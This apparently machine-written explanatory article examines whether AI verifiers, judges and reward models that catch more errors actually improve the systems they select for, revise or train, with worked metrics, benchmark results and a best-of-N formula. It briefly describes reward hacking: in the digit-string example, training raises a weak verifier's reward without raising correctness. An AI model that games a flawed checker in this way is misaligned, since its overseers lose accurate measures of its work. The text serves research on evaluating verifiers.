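# Whether better error detection by AI feedback models improves the systems they guide

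## What AI feedback models are and how other systems use their verdicts

An AI feedback model is a program or machine-learning model that evaluates the answers of another AI system, called the generator. Feedback models range from a few lines of code that compare two numbers to language models larger than the generator. Developers rely on them because people cannot read everything a language model produces, especially during training, which may involve thousands or millions of batches of answers. Developers can use the feedback to pick one of several answers, prompt a revision, or train the generator to give better answers.

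A feedback model that catches more errors leads to better final answers less reliably than one would expect. Researchers have tested this in each of the three uses.

### The kinds of feedback model

A useful running example comes from Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? Suppose a generator writes two solutions. One lists the eight primes from 2 to 19 and adds them to get the correct answer, 77. The other also includes 1, which is not a prime, but adds correctly and gets 78.

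The simplest feedback model is a rule that extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. If the key gives 77, the rule accepts 77 and rejects 78, regardless of the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, that a string-matching rule may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source tool, reduces this problem by testing whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent.

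For a program that sums the primes below n, the counterpart of the rule is a unit test, which runs the program on an input whose correct output is known and compares the results. A program that counts 1 as a prime returns 78 for n = 20, instead of 77, and fails. A program that wrongly includes n itself in the sum passes this test, because 20 isn't prime. Only a test at a prime such as 19 exposes that bug. Rules and unit tests are both verifiers, meaning that they only accept or reject an answer.

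A language-model judge is more flexible. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a small language model receives the question, the reference answer and the generator's answer, and must output "YES" or "NO". The project used this judge for trivia and medical questions, Math-Verify for most of its mathematics and unit tests for code, which is a fairly typical arrangement. A judge can also work without a reference answer, but it must then work out for itself whether the generator's answer is correct. It can also score an answer from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two solutions.

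A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. The usual kind learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. As Lambert explains, the standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), where r is the score. If the correct solution, ending in 77, scores 2 and the one ending in 78 scores 1, the model predicts that people would choose the correct one about 73% of the time. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, so a score has no meaning by itself. An outcome reward model instead learns from right-or-wrong labels and estimates the probability that an answer is correct; *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early example. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) connects reward models to verifiers by defining the probability that an answer with reward score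 r would pass the verifier. This probability rises steeply with r if the reward model is useful.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In one output format in *ScalePRM* (2025), the model labels every step "correct" or "incorrect" and then gives a final verdict. On the solution ending in 78, a good process reward model would label the step that calls 1 a prime "incorrect" and the additions after it "correct". Finding the bad step is a separate ability from noticing that the final answer is wrong, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends measuring both.

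Finally, some models, called critics, write critiques such as "1 has only one divisor, so it is not a prime; remove it and add again." A critique contains more information than a score, including how to fix the error, but an algorithm that needs a number can't easily use it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives this as a reason critiques are hard to use in reinforcement learning.

These tools can give different verdicts on the same answer, partly because they test different things. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that is asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 and uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr. By coincidence it gets the right number, 4π, which it writes as "4pi". A rule-based checker rejects the answer because it cannot match "4pi" to "4π". A judge that looks only at the result accepts it, while one that reads the derivation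 rejects it. Human annotators found such lucky guesses in about 17% of the responses that Wang and colleagues collected on science and engineering problems. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as correct before they can measure a feedback model's accuracy, and most studies use the final answer.

### Selecting, revising and training

In selection, a feedback model picks one of several answers to a question. This is usually done with best-of-N, where a system generates N answers and submits the one the feedback model prefers. The gains can be large. With *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which uses a language model to score candidates, accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 71.5% to 90.0%. The same method can choose among candidate next steps during a task.

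However, selection can only choose among answers that have already been generated. Rejecting the solution that ends in 78 helps only if the pool also contains one that ends in 77 and the feedback model ranks that one first. The probability that at least one of the N answers in the pool is correct is called coverage. If all N are wrong, even a perfect verifier can only reject them.

Revision can escape that limit. The generator receives the question, a first answer and some feedback, and writes a new answer. But more has to go right, because the generator must replace a flagged error with something correct, when it could easily make a different mistake, and must leave a good answer intact when the critic wrongly objects to it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, gave generators up to nine rounds of critique from language-model judges. No judge's critiques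 beat both submitting the generator's default answer and picking the best of ten, which needed less compute. When the researchers read more than a hundred of the revisions, they found judges giving high marks to wrong solutions that were easy to follow and criticizing the style of correct ones. The result shows that a detected error may not get corrected, but the judges were small by current standards and date from 2024, so it is weak evidence of what the best critics can do now.

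Training updates the generator using questions, its own answers and a score for each answer. At test time, the generator usually answers without the feedback model. Detecting an error in training therefore improves later answers only if the generator sometimes produces a better answer to the same question, the update weakens the tendency that caused the error (such as treating 1 as a prime), and the change carries over to questions outside the training set.

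### Reinforcement learning and the group comparison

Most training of this kind is reinforcement learning, in which the generator is called the policy. The policy writes several answers to a question, the feedback model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scored answers more probable and lower-scored ones less so. The adjusted policy then repeats the process. It learns from its own high-scoring attempts rather than from example solutions.

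The algorithm needs a standard for "higher-scored". Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the standard from the other answers to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy answers the primes question eight times, and a verifier gives the two correct answers of 77 a reward of 1 and the six wrong answers of 78 a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

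If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, the mean rises to 0.375 and the advantage of each correct answer falls to about +1.29. The accepted wrong answer gets the same advantage, because the algorithm cannot distinguish it from the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

With a process reward model, GRPO can give different parts of an answer different credit. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, each piece of text receives the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. The penalty for calling 1 a prime therefore applies to the text up to and including that step, but not to the addition that follows.

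In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. It improved the model's majority vote over many samples but did not change the chance that at least one sample was right. In that experiment, at least, training mostly made correct answers more frequent when the model could already produce them, so its effect was similar to selecting among the model's existing answers.

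In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a function supplies the rewards by checking outputs, for example against an answer key or with unit tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies them. Lambert's example of a task for RLHF is a request to explain opportunity cost, where clarity and completeness matter and there is no answer key. Errors therefore differ between the two methods. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer is mistaken about a fact that anyone can check, while a reward model that prefers the worse of two explanations has departed from the choices of a particular group of people, who may not agree among themselves.

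### What it would take to answer the question

The question is how much downstream accuracy rises when the feedback model errs less often but the generator, the tasks, the number of answers or training steps, and the procedure stay the same. Downstream accuracy is the share of tasks that the guided system gets right according to a trusted check independent of the feedback model.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why that independence matters, using an artificial task in which a language model has to write a string of twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two digits, so a response that gets only those two right earns the same reward as a perfect one. Average reward can therefore rise during training while the number of correct strings does not. Anyone who measured success by the verifier's verdicts would miss this. Training with a language-model judge and then evaluating with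 a judge from the same family carries a milder form of the same risk.

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark may not measure how well it can guide another system. Zhou and colleagues compared two judges, Skywork-Critic 8B and 70B, that score only four points apart on RewardBench, a standard test of judges. They differed much more in best-of-N selection, where a judge picks from several answers by the same generator. On a scale where 0 means no better than the generator's default answer and 1 means always finding the best answer available, the smaller judge scored 0.04 and the larger 0.18. RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so differences in style can reveal the better one. In best-of-N, all the answers come from one generator, so the judge mostly loses that help.

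In *RemoteZero* (2026), a study of locating objects in satellite and aerial images, the verifier with the highest verification score did not train the best model. But the score was the average probability of a "Yes" when the verifier was given a correct image region. A verifier that approved everything would have scored 100%, so the score did not measure error detection.

The strongest evidence for a close link comes from Wang and colleagues. They scored verifiers on 2,530 expert-labelled answers, chosen because they were hard to judge, and then used some of the verifiers to train two Qwen3 base models. The last two columns of the table below give each trained model's average over seven benchmarks.

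| Verifier | Accuracy on PRIME (%) | 8B model after training (%) | 14B model after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 17.1 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify | 65.9 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6 | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Across the five model-based verifiers, a linear fit on verifier accuracy explains 94% of the variation in results for the 8B model and 92% for the 14B model. This correlation is strong, but it rests on only five data points. Wang and colleagues left Math-Verify out of the calculation. It was the least accurate verifier, yet it led to a better 8B model than the two next least accurate verifiers did. It also produced about 73% of the total gain that GPT-OSS-120B did, so most of the benefit came from having a verifier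 at all.

The correlation also doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. The verifiers differ in size, training, how they handle odd formats and which wrong answers they accept, and any of these could have affected the results. Gupta and Joshi report cases where the link nearly vanishes or reverses. xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward, and a judge that used checklists trained better policies than specialised reward models that had scored higher on RewardBench.

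Wang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by using GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier twice, once rewarding correct final answers and once also requiring a sound derivation. The stricter reward raised the 8B model's average from 37.1% to 41.7% and the 14B model's from 43.2% to 47.1%, although the 14B model dropped by almost ten points on SuperGPQA, one of the seven benchmarks. The verifier's size and model family cannot explain these differences. But the experiment changed what the verifier checked, which is not quite the same as reducing its errors on a fixed task.

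Researchers isolate the effect of a verifier's error rate most cleanly by starting with a verifier they trust, flipping a known share of its verdicts at random, and training otherwise identical generators. But real verifiers do not err at random. They consistently make the same mistakes, such as rejecting the correct answer "4pi" or accepting a certain kind of bad derivation, and a generator can learn during training which kind they accept.

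## How error detection is measured on correct and incorrect answers

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. Few verifiers make both mistakes equally often, and the two cause different kinds of harm, so a single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Researchers therefore count a verifier's verdicts separately for correct and incorrect answers.

### Counting verdicts against the truth

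Suppose a judge evaluates 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. It accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Answer is wrong | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The rows give the judge's rates. Its true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, 720/800 or 90%. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, 40/200 or 20%, so it detects 80% of errors. The Youden index, J, is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, here 0.70. A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, reversing every verdict would improve the judge.

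The columns show how far to trust a particular verdict. Acceptance precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 720/760, or 94.7%. Error-flag precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, here 160/240, or 66.7%. So a third of this judge's rejections are mistaken, even though it accepts nine in ten correct answers.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 880/1,000 or 88%. It can be high even if a judge detects no errors, since a judge that accepted every answer here would score 80%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the judge's success rates on correct answers (90%) and wrong ones (80%), which gives 85%. It always equals (1 + J)/2, so a judge that accepts every answer, with J = 0, scores 50%.

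Papers differ on whether "positive" means correct or erroneous. For Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count errors as positive, so a false positive is a premature objection and a false negative is a missed error. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) seems to use both conventions. According to its text, a training method lowered both the false positive rate and the true positive rate, but in the table the true positive rate goes up. The two agree only if "positive" means correct in the text and erroneous in the table.

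### The same judge on a weaker generator

If the same judge grades 1,000 answers from a generator that is right only 20% of the time, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct answers and 160 of the 800 wrong ones. Acceptance precision falls to 180/340, or 52.9%, and error-flag precision rises to 640/660, or 97.0%. Both precisions change even though the judge still accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones.

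The calculation is easiest with odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate, here 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. Odds of 4 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become 1.125 to 1. Similarly, a rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.80/0.10 = 8.

A critic can therefore get less useful as the generator improves, even if the critic's error rates stay the same. If a generator were right 95% of the time, about 70% of this judge's objections would be mistaken.

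A precision figure alone gives little information about a verifier. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, so the verifier's error flags had a precision of 61.5%. Calculating how often the verifier rejects correct answers also requires the number of correct answers it accepted.

### Scores, thresholds and pairs

Turning a reward model's scores into verdicts requires choosing a threshold above which answers are accepted. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer to an easy question a score of 5 and a wrong one 4, and gives the correct answer to a hard question 2 and a wrong one 1. With a threshold of 4.5, it accepts half the correct answers and no wrong ones. With a threshold of 1.5, it accepts all the correct answers and half the wrong ones. Both thresholds give a J of 0.5, even though they produce opposite kinds of error.

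The ROC curve plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75. A perfect model has an area of 1 and a random one has an area of 0.5. The area is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use.

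Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of answers to the same question in which the better answer gets the higher score. The reward model in the example ranks both pairs correctly, so it scores 100%, even though no single threshold separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. This is good enough for best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same question, but not for deciding whether to accept an answer at all.

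Some verifiers output the probability that an answer is correct, so it matters whether those probabilities are accurate. About 90% of the answers that a calibrated verifier scores at 0.9 are correct. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. Calibration matters in this paper because its system stops generating as soon as one answer's score passes a threshold. A verifier that ranked answers perfectly but overstated every probability would stop the system too early.

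### VerifyBench

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* to test verifiers that have access to a reference answer. They collected questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources and sorted them by type of answer: numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice options and free text. Twenty-two models answered 8,000 of these questions. At least two people labelled each answer considered for the benchmark, and a third settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because the two classes are the same size, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and J is twice the accuracy minus one.

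The best judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.9%, which gives a J of about 0.92. Qwen3-32B scored 95.8%, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 61.0%. Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, scored 67.0% overall, with 85.6% on numbers and 51.6% on free text, which it wasn't designed to handle.

To build a harder version, Yan and colleagues had five strong language models judge about 1.45 million answers and kept those on which the models split three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 answers remained, 291 correct and 709 wrong. Scores were much lower on this version, with gpt-oss-120b and the specialised verifier CompassVerifier-32B highest at 87.9%. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 72.6%, and Qwen3-32B's fell to 71.8%.

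Scores on the hard set can mislead in two ways. First, about 71% of the answers are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score almost as high as GPT-4o. This may partly explain why Math-Verify, which tends to reject answers, did better on the hard set (76.0%) than on the standard one. Second, the five models used to select the cases were bound to score low. When five judges split three to two, at most three can be right, so the models could average no more than 60% at selection. They averaged about 61% in the final evaluation. Their drop reflects how Yan and colleagues chose the cases and is little evidence of how often such cases occur in practice, so the scores of models outside the five are more informative.

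Removing the reference answer from the standard set lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 19 points for all of the 12 judge models tested except a one-billion-parameter Llama, which scored below chance in both conditions. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, which cuts its J from 0.92 to 0.58.

Reward models, which do not use a reference, had similar trouble. Yan and colleagues asked several to pick the correct answer from each pair. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 93.3%, was right on 63.5% of the pairs, while the best on VerifyBench reached 78.0% after scoring only 82.1% on RewardBench. Pairwise accuracy clearly depends a great deal on which pairs a benchmark contains. (Yan and colleagues also found that judges with higher VerifyBench scores trained better generators.)

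### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

In VerifyBench, a verifier gives one verdict per answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder task, in which the model reads a solution in numbered steps and must identify the first step that contains an error, or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is debatable whether they are correct. In the primes example, once a solution has put 1 on the list, the addition that follows is correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers.

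The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error with a reference solution at hand. The team discarded a solution if five annotators could not produce three matching labels. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

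Among solutions with correct final answers, the annotators found a flawed step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The choice between judging the answer and judging the reasoning therefore matters much more on hard problems. The solutions came from 2024 models, and the proportions may differ for current ones.

Zheng and colleagues measure a model's accuracy on erroneous solutions (a) and on correct solutions (b), then take the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). They call it the F1 score, a name that usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their version doesn't depend on the proportion of solutions that are correct. It is also stricter than a measure of error detection alone, since a model that rejects a faulty solution but marks the wrong step as the error gets no credit.

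The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of first errors a model locates and the share of correct solutions it recognises, so it is low when either share is low. A model that approved every solution would score zero. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects results for OlympiadBench in which Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct located 19.5% of first errors and recognised 97.3% of correct solutions, while QwQ-32B-Preview scored 61.4% and 54.6%. Their ordinary averages are almost equal, at 58.4 and 58.0, but their F1 scores are 32.5 and 57.8.

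Models with nearly the same F1 score can behave differently. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, extra training raised a reward model's accuracy on erroneous MATH solutions from 67.0% to 72.6% but lowered its accuracy on correct ones from 91.1% to 82.0%. Its F1 score barely changed, from 77.2 to 77.0. Which version is better depends on how it is used. If a system rewrites every solution the model flags, the harm from wrongly flagging another nine percent of correct solutions could easily outweigh the benefit of finding more errors.

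When Zheng and colleagues published the benchmark in December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for much newer models. It also reports results on two harder benchmarks of mathematical proofs, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, measured by balanced accuracy on whole proofs.

| Model | ProcessBench (F1) | Hard2Verify (%) | IMO-GradingBench (%) |
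|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |

None of the 2026 models matches o1-mini's old score. The prompts differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but models are unlikely to have got worse at checking mathematics when they have improved so much at solving problems. Scores on ProcessBench have probably reached their ceiling. Its labels are uncertain on hard problems, where the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions. Models may also be stricter than the annotators, who counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity.

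The last two rows also suggest that a ProcessBench score partly measures agreement with a particular convention about what an error is. PRM800K is an older set of human labels for the steps of solutions to MATH problems, and LeanPRM is a set of proofs labeled by a formal proof checker. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K came within two points of the Claude models on ProcessBench but was roughly 20 to 30 points behind them on the proofs. The version trained on LeanPRM did much better on the proofs and worse on ProcessBench.

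Scores also drop outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues built a similar benchmark of 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. With extended reasoning switched off, Gemini-3.8-flash fell from 83.4 on ProcessBench to an average of 63.8 on the new problems, and GPT-5.5 fell from 72.7 to 50.1. The best process reward model on ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, fell from 78.3 to 37.4, perhaps because it was trained only on mathematics. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average on the new problems to 58.9 but added less than a point to Gemini's.

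When tool-using agents are evaluated, accuracy at finding the first error falls more on hard tasks than accuracy at judging individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's accuracy on individual steps fell from 76.7% on an easier set of tasks (HotPotQA) to 73.8% on a harder one (GAIA). Its accuracy at finding the first error fell from 70.0% to 53.2%.

### Error rates depend on the generator and the problem

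In practice, a judge's two rates change with the generator, although the base-rate example assumed they stay fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, which shares three authors with *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without references. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every question 64 times, and the researchers defined a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models answered it correctly.

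Stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To control for problem difficulty, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. They found that weak generators often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or fail to give a final answer. Strong generators are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks correct.

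Label errors could exaggerate the fall. If the answer key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it is recorded as missing one. Strong generators make fewer real errors, so these cases would make up a larger share of the errors counted against them. But the fall appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all the judges, including two that reasoned at length before deciding, so label errors are unlikely to explain most of it.

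A fall this large can remove most of the benefit of using a judge. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both a weak and a strong generator. If the weak generator is right half the time and the judge detects 68% of its errors, 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 points. If the strong generator is right 80% of the time and the judge detects only 17% of its errors, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of two points. If the judge still detected 68% of errors, that figure would be 92%.

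Problem difficulty mostly affected how often judges rejected correct answers. In the study's most striking result, cited by Gupta and Joshi, GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and saw that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the judge often gets it wrong and then rejects a correct answer that differs from its own. A larger automated analysis found such solving mistakes in 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems. How often judges detected wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty, except that the two reasoning models detected more errors on easier problems.

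Solving and comparing can even produce a negative J. If a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one, it rejects every correct answer because none matches its own. If the generators' wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the judge accepts half of the wrong answers. Its true acceptance rate is 0% and its false acceptance rate is 50%, so J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues use this effect to explain why judges scored below 50% balanced accuracy on hard reasoning questions with few options.

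More capable judges did better on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with a judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. Even the best of these judges solved such problems no more than about 60% of the time. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of where current models would level off. There is less reason to expect the generator effect to go away, because better generators are released about as quickly as better judges.

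A benchmark score therefore measures how well a judge evaluates a particular generator's answers to a particular set of problems. During training, the generator changes with every update, so a judge tested on the generator's answers at the start may be much worse at catching its errors by the end.

### Typical errors of rules, unit tests and judges

Rules that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers such rules accept are correct, but that the rules accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers come in more forms, the rules accept between 35% and 58% of correct answers. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. Some checkers also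 accept wrong answers, such as one that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because they only try some inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 19–29%. For MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong, because the extended tests also had errors.

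Language-model judges lean towards acceptance, though less uniformly. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark with the same name, compared general models with specially trained verifiers on 3,989 expert-level science and mathematics answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, accepted 93.7% of correct answers and had an overall accuracy of 83.5%. The trained verifier xVerify-9B-C accepted only 84.8% of correct answers, missing valid ones that were phrased unusually, but its overall accuracy was 91.0%. Since 45% of the answers were correct, these figures imply that the general model accepted about 25% of incorrect answers and the trained verifier about 4%.

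The table below sets these two verifiers beside three from Gupta and Joshi's survey. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model with a threshold.

| Verifier | Test set | Correct answers rejected (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2 | 33.6 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Artificially corrupted answers | 39.2 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
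| xVerify-9B-C | Li and colleagues' VerifyBench | 15.2 | about 4 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Li and colleagues' VerifyBench | 6.3 | about 25 | 0.69 |

The test sets differ, so small differences in J are not meaningful. The language-model verifier and AceMath-7B-RM have broadly similar J values but nearly opposite faults, which no single summary number would show.

A verifier's type doesn't determine whether it tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. In one project that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model wrote extra tests to stop wrong programs from passing, but 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected a program known to be correct. The extra tests therefore replaced one kind of error with the other.

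General models that are too lenient when comparing an answer with a reference can be too critical when asked to find a mistake. On solutions that contained an error, Sun and colleagues found that four leading process reward models missed the first error 52.7% of the time on average and flagged an earlier, correct step 22.7% of the time. For four language models, the figures were 26.6% and 28.6%. GPT-5.5 missed only 18.1% of first errors but flagged an earlier, correct step in 41.7% of cases.

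## Choosing the best of several answers

A verifier's two error rates and the generator's accuracy are enough to calculate how often a simple selection system succeeds. In this calculation, catching more errors can raise the success rate a great deal or not at all, depending mainly on how many answers the system draws.

### The success formula

Suppose a system draws N answers to a question, discards those the verifier rejects, and submits one of the rest at random. If the verifier rejects all N, the system submits nothing and fails. Let p be the solve rate (the chance that a single answer is correct), t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves an exact formula for this system's chance of success.

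An answer is correct and also gets past the verifier with probability a = tp. The verifier accepts an answer, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). It therefore rejects all N answers with probability (1 − s)^N, and at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Given a survivor, the submitted answer is correct with probability a/s, which is the acceptance precision. Multiplying the two gives

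success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The table applies the formula to a generator that is right 20% of the time.

| Verifier | N = 1 (%) | N = 4 (%) | N = 16 (%) | Unlimited N (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 18.0 | 42.9 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 18.0 | 48.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| t = 1.0, f = 0.2 | 20.0 | 46.2 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| t = 0.45, f = 0.05 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 61.8 | 69.2 |
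| Perfect (t = 1, f = 0) | 20.0 | 59.0 | 97.2 | 100 |

With one answer, lowering the false acceptance rate from 0.2 to 0.1 doesn't change the success rate. A wrong answer fails whether the system submits it or withholds it, so the verifier can affect the result only by rejecting a correct answer, which lowers the success rate from the generator's unaided 20% to 18%. With four answers, the same improvement in the verifier adds 5.6 points, and with 16 answers it adds almost 16 points.

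As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling. Expressed as odds, this ceiling equals the generator's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. Drawing more answers can't raise it. Eliminating every wrongful rejection raises it only from 52.9% to 55.6%, because rejecting a correct answer only means the system has to draw again.

The fourth row shows a very strict verifier that rejects more than half of all correct answers. Its Youden index, J, is only 0.40, against 0.70 for the verifier in the first row, and it does much worse with one or four answers but better with 16. The result with 16 is compatible with the finding in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) that the shortfall of a system that submits the first accepted answer shrinks linearly with J, because the paper's formula also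 includes s, the share of answers that the verifier accepts. When the formula is rearranged, the ceiling exceeds the solve rate by p(1 − p)J/s. The strict verifier has the lower J, but it accepts 13% of answers rather than 34%, and the smaller s more than compensates.

In this model, a verifier that catches more errors while accepting just as many correct answers never does worse. *T1* (2025) proves a similar result for choosing the highest-scoring answer, in a toy setting where the generator is right half the time and the verifier scores each answer 0 or 1. In that setting, better error detection raises the chance of success whenever there are two or more answers to choose from.

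### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the answers to a given question are independent draws with the same p, t and f. It applies to one question at a time, but a benchmark result averages over questions that differ a lot. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems Iyengar examined.

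The verifier's errors vary between questions too, and here the variation can help. Suppose the verifier in the first row of the table accepts 40% of wrong answers on half the questions and none on the other half. Its average false acceptance rate is still 20%, but success at N = 16 rises from 52.9% to 65.9% because selection works almost perfectly on half the questions. Even an exact average false acceptance rate therefore does not determine how well a system will do.

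Answers to the same question can also depend on one another, for instance when a system asks the generator to vary an earlier attempt instead of starting over. Iyengar does not model this dependence and warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers could bias the formula, especially at large N.

### The ceiling in programming

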